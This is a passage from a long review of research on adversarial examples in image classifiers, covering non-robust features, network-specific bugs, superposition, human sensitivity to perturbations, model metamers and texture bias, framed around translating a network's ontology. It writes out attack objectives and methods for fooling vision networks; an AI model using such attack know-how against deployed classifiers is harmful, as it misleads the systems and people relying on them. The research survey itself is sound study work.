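The most modest explanation is that networks trained on relabelled images learn features people can recognise, such as colour, from changes too small for people to see. An attack designed to make a network classify a photograph of a cat as a deer might make the fur slightly browner. If it did this to thousands of photographs, a new network trained on them could learn that brown fur goes with "deer", which is true and easy to put into words.

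Goh measured this leakage in the random-target images and found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Leakage can't explain the fixed-target result, but it does mean that random-target scores overstate what non-robust features contribute.

### Errors peculiar to one network

Some adversarial examples contain nothing useful at all. Nakkiran made them by attacking one network while forcing the perturbation to leave similar networks unaffected. In the version that Crawford and colleagues reran, the attacker searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

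$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{f}(x'),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, $y$ is the correct label, and $\tilde{f}$ is the average output of several networks with the same design and training as $f$ but different random starting weights. The first term is small when $f$ gives $t$, and the second is small when the other networks still give $y$.

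Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such images and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks scored 11.3% when the training images were made with random targets and 7.8% when they were made with fixed ones. Both scores are close to the 10% expected from guessing and far below those of networks trained on images from ordinary attacks.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, so this result is compatible with their position. Nakkiran also had to add a term to the attack to get his examples, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary attacks produce similar ones.

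Crawford and colleagues set out to measure this. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then showed each original photograph and its altered version to four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Finally, they divided by the average distance between ordinary photographs from the two classes involved:

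$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde{f}(x),\, \tilde{f}(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary images of the two classes}}$$

Suppose the attack made a network classify an image of a cat as a deer. A score near 1 means that the other four networks' outputs for the altered and original images differ about as much as their outputs for a real deer and a real cat. A score near 0 means that their outputs hardly changed, so only the attacked network had the weakness. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug. The table counts successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

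| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: attacks below 0.10 | Adversarially trained network: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network: attacks below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
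| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks on the ordinary network mostly found bugs, while nearly all attacks at 8/255 changed something that the other networks also detect. The exact proportions depend on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. A smaller network trained on photographs of house numbers showed the same trend, with the share of bugs falling from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. The panda attack used a budget of about 1.8/255, within the range where bugs were common on CIFAR-10. But ImageNet photographs have many more pixels to spread a change over, so the proportions may be quite different there.

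The high percentages for the adversarially trained network are shares of a small number of successful attacks. At 5/255, bugs affected roughly 4% of its test images, compared with about 14% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training therefore seems to protect against bugs as well as making features more robust.

Bugs also behave differently from other adversarial examples. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images from an ordinary attack at 16/255, the network still gave the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images made by Nakkiran's method kept the attacker's label only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises a network during training when small changes to its weights greatly increase its error. At 1/255, this cut the share of attacks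 scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average Euclidean distance an attacker needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Since the method removed many bugs but left the shared features just as fragile, the two weaknesses probably have different causes.

The measure has limits. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum, and they warn that the measure may not work for network designs whose results vary a lot between training runs. For the question of ontology, a bigger problem is that all five networks had the same design and training. If either gave them all the same quirk, the measure would count the quirk as a feature of the data.

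### Shortcuts tied to one way of training

One way to check for shared quirks is to change how the networks learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three self-supervised methods, which need only unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. A linear classifier, trained with labels, then predicts each image's label from the network's internal features.

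Li and colleagues followed Ilyas and colleagues in building two versions of CIFAR-10, one in which only robust features should predict the label and one in which only non-robust features should. They trained networks on each version with all four methods and tested them on ordinary images. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved after training on ordinary images. They used the lowest of the four ratios to measure a feature's usefulness.

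Robust features scored 0.791 on this measure and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, supervised training reached a ratio of 0.645 with the non-robust features, but contrastive learning reached only 0.074 and diffusion 0.141. With the robust features, supervised training reached 0.880, contrastive learning 0.775 and diffusion 0.861.

Self-supervised networks also have non-robust features, and these too transfer poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues built images from the non-robust features of a contrastive network. Another contrastive network trained on these images correctly labelled 60.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 18.7% for supervised training, 13.7% for diffusion and 10.1% for masked image modelling. In a partial exception, contrastive learning did almost as well on images built from a masked-image network's features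 (21.7%) as masked image modelling did (22.2%).

Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Some transfer between training methods was still possible. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.5% to 70.3%, and when Li and colleagues simplified that objective to a comparison between the original and the altered image, accuracy fell to 33.2%. A direct attack on a supervised classifier reduced its accuracy to 0.8%.

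If Li and colleagues are right about these results, non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of training. Li and colleagues compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label. This would explain why separately trained classifiers agree about the features, since the classifiers have all learned the same task in the same way. The features would then reveal little about how machine vision in general divides up the world, and even less about the world itself.

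But the comparison favours robust features. To create the robust images, Li and colleagues could change a starting photograph as much as they liked, so the result could visibly resemble its label. For the non-robust images, they limited the change to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, so a picture labelled "deer" could still look just like a truck. The label directs a supervised network to the faint deer pattern, but a network trained to fill in missing patches gets no labels and is likely to learn about trucks instead. Its failure suggests that the method doesn't pick up the pattern from such images, but the pattern may still predict deer in ordinary photographs.

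Li and colleagues also assume that a truly useful feature should be useful to many kinds of learner. That is a reasonable test of generality, but a feature can be real without being general. The extra colours some birds see are real, but they would fail this test because most mammals can't detect them.

Li and colleagues also raise doubts about the robust images. Under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than PGD alone, supervised networks trained on one robust version of CIFAR-10 kept 12.4% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255. With another version, the least robust training method produced 0.23% accuracy. They conclude that fragile features in the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

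### Small parts of recognisable things

A perturbation might look like noise because it shows only a small piece of something familiar. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to details such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A person would not recognise such a detail on its own, and an attacker can alter it with a small change to the image. In ordinary photographs, however, the detail appears with the rest of the animal. The paper calls this entanglement, and contrasts it with features that respond to statistical accidents in the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

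To test the idea, they trained a network on random-target images, so that it should learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the network would do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, with images built from networks of varying robustness, it scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it scored between 24.3% and 31.4%, compared with about 11% for guessing.

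Leakage could produce the same result, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with fixed targets. Any robust features the network learned would now point to the wrong label and lower its score, so accuracy above chance is a minimum estimate of the entanglement. The ImageNet scores remained clearly above chance, at 21.8% to 24.4%. The CIFAR-10 scores fell to between 11.1% and 14.3%, only slightly better than guessing.

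The experiment is valid only if the robustified images contain no independent non-robust features. This is doubtful, because non-robust features reappear in networks trained on those images. Crawford and colleagues take their reappearance as support for entanglement, arguing that robust features are themselves built from many non-robust ones. It could also mean that some of the above-chance accuracy comes from fragile patterns that robustifying failed to remove.

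Springer and colleagues found further evidence that separately trained networks share more robust features than non-robust ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 58.3% of test images built from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% of those built from a slightly robust network's features. Attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label mostly failed to transfer to other networks when the source was an ordinary network, but worked much better when it was slightly robust. This may be because different networks learn different parts of the same object. One might rely on a dog's nose and another on its ears, while a robust network has to use more of the dog.

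### Features that overlap inside the network

The accounts so far treat a feature mainly as a response to something in the image. Superposition concerns how the network stores its features. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many researchers think that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A layer's activity is then roughly a sum

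$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. If the number of features $k$ is no larger than the number of dimensions $n$, all the directions can be at right angles, and changing one feature leaves the readings of the others alone. A network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. If every direction has length 1, the reading for feature $j$ becomes

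$$h \cdot v_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is usually small, because most features are absent from most images, and networks can learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. If a "deer" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features, raising each of those by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the deer reading. The perturbation would look like noise, because it would be a mixture of 200 small changes with nothing in common except their overlap with "deer".

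Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small artificial networks trained to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features a network packs into the same space. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared between 10% and 100% of the time. More superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, except for a dip when the features arranged themselves in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

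*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* adds a test with a known right answer. A small network receives several groups of numbers, one group per class, and has to say which group has the largest sum. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true one. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks did succeed, and their form was predictable. The best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ changes each input in proportion to

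$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$$

which is how much more that input's direction overlaps with the target class than with the original one. Perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations scored about 0. These attacks often changed inputs for classes that had nothing to do with either label.

Real networks are harder to test because nobody has a complete list of their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of candidate features and reconstructs a layer's activity from only a few of them at a time. Its reconstructions should be less accurate when many features overlap. They were more accurate for more robust networks, as one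 would expect if adversarial training had reduced superposition. Attacks also activated more candidate features. In the last stage of the network, the average number active rose from 126 on ordinary photographs to 351 after a PGD attack, but only to 128 after a one-step attack like the one on the panda.

These results are less conclusive than those from the small networks. Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness in ResNet-18 but not superposition, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability is due to superposition. Their evidence also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and its activations should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Reduced superposition might then be a side effect of greater robustness rather than its cause.

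*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference* describes an experiment that controlled superposition in a more realistic network, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. As the layer narrowed from ten dimensions to two, ordinary accuracy fell from 81% to 54%. Robustness fell further than this loss alone would explain, and more attacks transferred between networks. But this superposition was artificial, and the attacks didn't cause the original transformer to mislabel images.

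Superposition is also not necessary for adversarial examples. The same paper describes a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a third number. The network represents its features at right angles, without superposition, but small changes to the input still produce wrong answers by disturbing the precise values its calculation depends on.

### Artefacts that still predict

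Buckner argues that the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. The relabelling experiments suggest that non-robust features are useful for prediction on new images, which noise is not. But the features could still be artefacts, which arise when the input interacts with the method of processing it, rather than signal, meaning real properties of the things in the photograph.

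A lens flare, for example, helps predict where a light source is and how bright it is, but the flare's shape depends on the lens and matches nothing in the scene. Buckner also describes the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots near the edge. The overshoot helps locate the jump but is a poor guide to its height. Similarly, early image-generating networks produced a checkerboard pattern that contained information about the edges of objects. Engineers traced the pattern to the spacing of one operation in the network and found ways to reduce it.

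Scientists can use an artefact if they know how to interpret it. An astronomer might mistake a lens flare for a star, but the same flare could help to locate a lamp outside the frame. Whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on one's purpose. Buckner notes that one fan counted 721 lens flares in a *Star Trek* film whose director had wanted them there. Buckner's example of bird plumage shows that a feature isn't an artefact just because people can't see it.

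Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which describes something that is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that favours useful categories such as green. Buckner points out that this gives us a reason to trust our own categories, but not to think that others would fail. Non-robust features might also support reliable predictions, though a science built on them might not give people any sense of understanding.

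To separate artefacts from real properties, Buckner proposes working out which design choices produce which kinds of feature. Another test is triangulation, in which researchers look for the same feature with several different methods. The results of Li and colleagues look like a failure of triangulation, though their self-supervised networks may not have been a fair test. A third test is intervention, since a feature is less likely to be an artefact if changing it lets us control the thing we are studying. Buckner gives an example that fails this test. On a cycling route through a forest, flickering sunlight reliably brought on the visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

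### What each explanation implies about ontology

More than one of these explanations can be true, since they may apply to different features or to different parts of one perturbation. If non-robust features are patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, they are the best evidence for a non-human ontology. The network would be detecting real properties of deer and trucks that people don't perceive, and translating them into human terms would take new words or an instrument that made them visible. Leaked robust features are much less foreign, because a network that relies on them uses our concept of brown fur and only detects smaller amounts of it than people do.

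An adversarial example that is only a bug is not evidence about a network's ontology. If a perturbation makes one network classify a picture of a panda as "gibbon" while near-identical networks still classify it as "panda", there is probably no property of gibbons for a translator to describe. If asked what in the picture counts towards "gibbon", a direct translator should then answer "nothing", because the network has made an error that doesn't correspond to anything in photographs of gibbons. A human simulator would give the same answer for a different reason.

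If Li and colleagues are right, there are several non-human ontologies, each produced by a different training method. Someone who had translated the non-robust features of a supervised classifier would have to start again with a diffusion model. The results for robust features are more encouraging, because these features were useful under all four methods. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of convergence, and it occurs in the features people recognise most easily.

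On the entanglement account, the network and the person would both be responding to the dog, but the network would rely on parts too small for us to notice or name. Such a part might be awkward to describe, but we could at least point to the larger thing it belongs to. On the superposition account, each feature may be familiar on its own, and the difficulty is in separating them. We would have to do that with a sparse autoencoder or some better tool before translating them, and could still find features that nobody recognises.

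Someone who knows how an artefact arises can translate it into a description of its cause. A photographer can read a lens flare as "a bright light just outside the frame", although nothing in the scene looks like a flare. Translating a non-robust feature in this way would require finding out which property of the photograph and which step in the network's processing together produce the response.

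## Whether people perceive adversarial perturbations

The argument about ontology assumes that people don't perceive some of the patterns networks use. Researchers often call adversarial perturbations "imperceptible", but they use the word for four different claims. People may not notice that an image has changed. The change may not affect their judgement. They may be unable to make sense of the pattern even when someone points it out. And they may be unable to learn to use it, however long they practise. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A change that nobody notices can still bias a choice, and people may learn to read a pattern that makes no sense to them at first. Only the claim about learning would mean that people could never acquire a network's categories, and it has the least evidence.

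### Noticing the change

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested directly whether people notice perturbations, as a check on an experiment with a monkey. Fifty people saw two images in succession, each for a tenth of a second, and said whether the two were completely identical. When the images differed by a perturbation with a Euclidean budget of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were paying attention, since they scored 97.4% on trials with two obviously different photographs.

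A budget of 1 is very small. It changes each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph by about two-thirds of one brightness level if spread evenly. The panda perturbation measures about 2.7 on the same scale, so this result doesn't establish that people would fail to notice it.

Other work infers whether people can see a change instead of asking them. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats perturbations of 2/255 as imperceptible because two standard measures of image quality stay above the values at which, according to an earlier study, people stop seeing differences. It takes this as support for the hypothesis that the perturbations hardly change brain activity. That hypothesis is about the perturbations' effects rather than their visibility, and experiments with perturbations of the same size cast doubt on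 it.

### Effects on judgement

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 levels, enough to notice on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation upside down, which should reduce accuracy as much if perturbations only make pictures harder to see.

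The flipped perturbations caused fewer errors. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants as Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, in which adversarial perturbations caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than flipped ones. Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures that matched neither label, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog". People forced to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the target label more than half the time.

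When people had no time limit, the perturbations generally didn't change what they saw. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a longer look gives feedback connections in the brain time to correct the error. They also allow that people may remain vulnerable to attacks that researchers can't find using these networks, which lack such connections. In an untimed version with 50 people, Veerabadran and colleagues found errors on 13.5% of perturbed pictures and 8.9% of controls. They accept that the perturbations may have covered details people needed, which could explain some of the errors.

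They therefore ran three more experiments, each with about 390 people, smaller perturbation budgets (2 to 16 levels) and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most convincing experiment, one version had a perturbation aimed at "cat" and the other a perturbation aimed at "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like picture in others. Since the pair was the same for both questions, a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not produce the expected answer to both.

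People chose the expected picture on average 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At the smallest budget, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a network not used to design the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. People made few errors when naming a single altered picture, even at a budget of 16, so the perturbation influences people's choices without changing the category they see.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared effect to complex statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. People may be responding partly to faint outlines. In a further experiment, 396 people preferred perturbations from a network based on self-attention to those from a convolutional one, and the preferred perturbations contained more edges. But the overlap between people and networks is small. Across individual pictures, the bias in people correlated with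 the bias in a separate network at only 0.13 to 0.29. The main perturbations also came from groups of networks, which makes them more likely to reflect shared features than bugs in any one network, so the results don't show that people respond to such bugs.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

The effects are much larger when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who chose among nine animal categories. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm of up to 30, and random noise of that size doesn't disturb recognition. At the maximum size, perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 led people to choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time, while those from an ordinary ResNet-50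 had almost no effect.

When perturbations made with the robust network targeted a particular category, people reported that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same perturbation budget had no such effect. People needed about twice as much perturbation as a second robust network for the same disruption. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

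However, a budget of 30 is large, equivalent to changing every number in the image by nearly 20 brightness levels. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that anyone can fool people with a budget above 20 by pasting in a small picture of the target. Gaziv and colleagues compared their method with blending but not with pasting. Their experiment therefore shows that a change which efficiently raises a robust network's score for "dog" often makes the picture look like a dog to people too, but not that invisible changes control what people see.

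Guo and colleagues looked for a similar sensitivity in the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. An attacker can compute an artificial network's gradient exactly but not a brain's, so the researchers trained a network to predict how each site would respond. They used this network to design perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and retrained the network on the responses, repeating the cycle over six days. To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided the change in each response by how much that response normally varied across photographs.

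By this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity could only be higher, because the attacks came from an imperfect model of them. On average, a perturbation with a budget of 4 made a site respond to its least preferred category of picture as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred. A budget of 10 produced a stronger response, but the altered picture usually didn't look like the most preferred category.

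The sites even responded to perturbations with a budget of 1, which people couldn't detect. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct the disturbance at a later stage or across many neurons, or that perception may be less stable than it seems. The neurons and the detection scores came from different species, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used existing brain scans of people looking at photographs. It reports that robust models of the brain's responses have brain-like directions of sensitivity and standard models don't, but notes that the effect of such perturbations on the human brain itself is unknown.

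### Why some perturbations look meaningful

Adversarial attacks follow a network's gradient. If an ordinary network's score depends on many weak, fine-grained clues, as Goh suggested, the quickest way to raise the score is to adjust all of them slightly, and the combined change looks like noise. An adversarially trained network relies less on such clues, so an attack that raises its score for "dog" has to add something larger and more coordinated, like a snout or an ear.

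*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that matter to people, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks gradually turned one kind of object into another. Some of this agreement with people is built in, because researchers train the network to ignore small changes that they expect people to ignore too.

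Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found meaningful gradients without adversarial training, in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common label. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks trained against perturbations so small that the networks were not very robust. Conversely, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) reports that training networks directly to have meaningful gradients made them more robust.

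*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a geometric explanation. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of possible pixel grids, and can be pictured as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all such grids. Ordinary training controls a network's scores on this surface but has little control over them just off it, so the gradient can point towards images that no camera would produce. If a network is robust to changes that move an image off the surface, its gradient mostly runs along the surface, from one plausible picture towards another. This fits the observation that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble those of diffusion models, which point towards more probable images.

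The difference between the two explanations matters for ontology because the noise-like pattern contains real information about dogs if it is a mixture of weak clues, but may contain none if it merely points away from realistic images. In the fixed-target experiment, a network trained on such patterns could recognise ordinary photographs, so at least part of the pattern must be informative. The rest may still be a by-product of scores that training did not control.

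A network with meaningful gradients can still classify pictures differently from people. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked 60 people to choose between two categories for images designed so that pairs of networks would classify them differently. Classifications by 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the images matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

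Broader comparisons give similar results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measures whether two systems' internal evidence for a category rises and falls together from image to image. By this measure, nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkey visual cortex than other networks were, although those with similar training closely resembled each other. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 networks on 105 tests, many of which measure similarity to human behaviour or primate brains. The average behavioural score explained at most 6% of the variation in robustness, but some individual tests, especially those concerning texture and shape, predicted robustness much better.

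### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can interpret adversarial images by asking them to guess what label a network had given. Most of the images were "fooling" images, patterns such as coloured blobs or television static that networks confidently label as familiar objects, rather than slightly altered photographs. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and chose between the network's label and a random one taken from another pattern. They chose the network's label 74% of the time.

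Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was close to 90% in several experiments. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that this measure doesn't show how weak the agreement was. Someone choosing among 48 labels for 48 images counted as agreeing with the network after two matches. Under this rule, blindfolded people would appear to agree about 45% of the time. The table gives the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

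| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, guessing the network's | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight images for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
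| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Average agreement was above chance in every experiment, but a few images accounted for much of it, including one that looked like a chain-link fence. For others, people may have used colour or outline to rule out labels. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns, giving 100 people a choice of four labels that all shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement across the ten patterns was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was 49.8% among another 100 people who saw random alternatives.

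The researchers picked the rival labels because they looked plausible, so lower agreement was to be expected. Their other results are harder to dismiss. When they generated new static-like images to fool two networks, people matched them to labels no better than chance overall, and no individual image scored significantly above chance. People also scored slightly below chance when they chose between plausible labels for images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people recognise superficial features in some adversarial images but can't use them, as networks do, to single out one category.

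The evidence is weaker for small perturbations. The altered digits are the closest case, and agreement on them was only about five percentage points above chance, even though the attack could change up to 14% of the pixels. The altered patches were easier to interpret, but some looked like tiny pictures of the target object. Elsayed and colleagues say that people see no meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified, but their experiment did not test this.

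### Whether people could learn the patterns

None of these experiments tried to teach people what a perturbation means. Gaziv and colleagues generally corrected wrong answers only for unaltered pictures, so participants had little chance to learn from the altered ones. Researchers could test this directly by telling people the target label after each guess, then seeing whether they could identify the target in new images. The relabelled photographs from Ilyas and colleagues would make this a demanding test, because people who succeeded would have learned some of the same non-robust features as the network.

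People would also need an instrument to detect patterns too faint to see. Anyone with both the original and perturbed versions of an image can subtract one from the other and magnify the difference, but an ordinary photograph has no second version to subtract. Reading its non-robust features would require a filter that could isolate them from a single image.

### Images that only the network finds alike

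The opposite of an adversarial example is a pair of images that a network represents in the same way but people find completely different. Researchers call such images metamers, and they show which differences a visual system ignores. The term comes from the study of colour. *MAME* (2025) explains that lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because human colour vision depends on only three types of sensor.

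Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for individual stages of a network. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage, then started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. They kept the result only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than random pairs of images match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. A metamer of a bird could look different from the original photograph, as long as people could still recognise a bird.

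In two experiments with 21 or 22 people each, metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks were easy to recognise. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people did little better than guess. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs. Among 25 such networks, robustness didn't significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were.

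Metamers bear directly on translation. Suppose $h(x)$ is the activity at some stage of the network and $c(x)$ is the category a person sees. If the person's category were a function of that activity, then

$$c(x) = g\big(h(x)\big)$$

for some function $g$, and any two images with the same activity would have the same human category. A late-stage metamer breaks this rule, because a person sees a bird in one image and noise in the other. A reporter that read only that stage couldn't tell them apart. In practice the two activities match closely rather than exactly, and the rule may still hold for ordinary photographs, which look nothing like most late-stage metamers.

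The failures also seem to be specific to each network. Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the metamers they recognised more easily were also easier for people to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that optimising one image to match the late-stage activity of several networks can produce a natural-looking, recognisable picture. One would expect this if networks share many of the distinctions people make but each also ignores some differences that others don't.

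Feather and colleagues consider whether every visual system, including each person's, might have such peculiarities. Nobody can generate metamers for an individual brain in this way, so they can't rule this out. But they doubt it, because changes in training and design removed many of the networks' peculiarities, which suggests that a system can recognise objects without them.

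## The finding that classifiers prefer texture to shape

In the late 2010s, researchers found that the standard image classifiers of the time relied on texture far more than people did. Anyone can see texture, whereas people mostly can't see adversarial perturbations or make sense of late-stage metamers.

This finding went against a common view that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The features that Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed seemed to support that view. But networks were known to be poor at recognising sketches, which keep an object's shape but leave out its texture. Sketches also look unlike photographs, so networks might fail on them simply because they are unfamiliar. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues therefore made images that look more like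 photographs and in which the shape matches one label and the texture another.

### How the cue-conflict test works

Geirhos and colleagues define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur. Repeated objects can also form a texture, as when bottles fill a photograph.

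They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories are five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. They kept only images that all four networks in the study labelled correctly, so that the networks could recognise both cues in every combined image.

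To combine an object with a texture they used style transfer, a technique for giving a photograph the look of a painting. It relies on a trained network to measure both pictures. For the object, it records how strong each of the network's features is at each position. For the texture, it multiplies the strengths of every pair of features at each position and adds up the products:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\, F_j(p)$$

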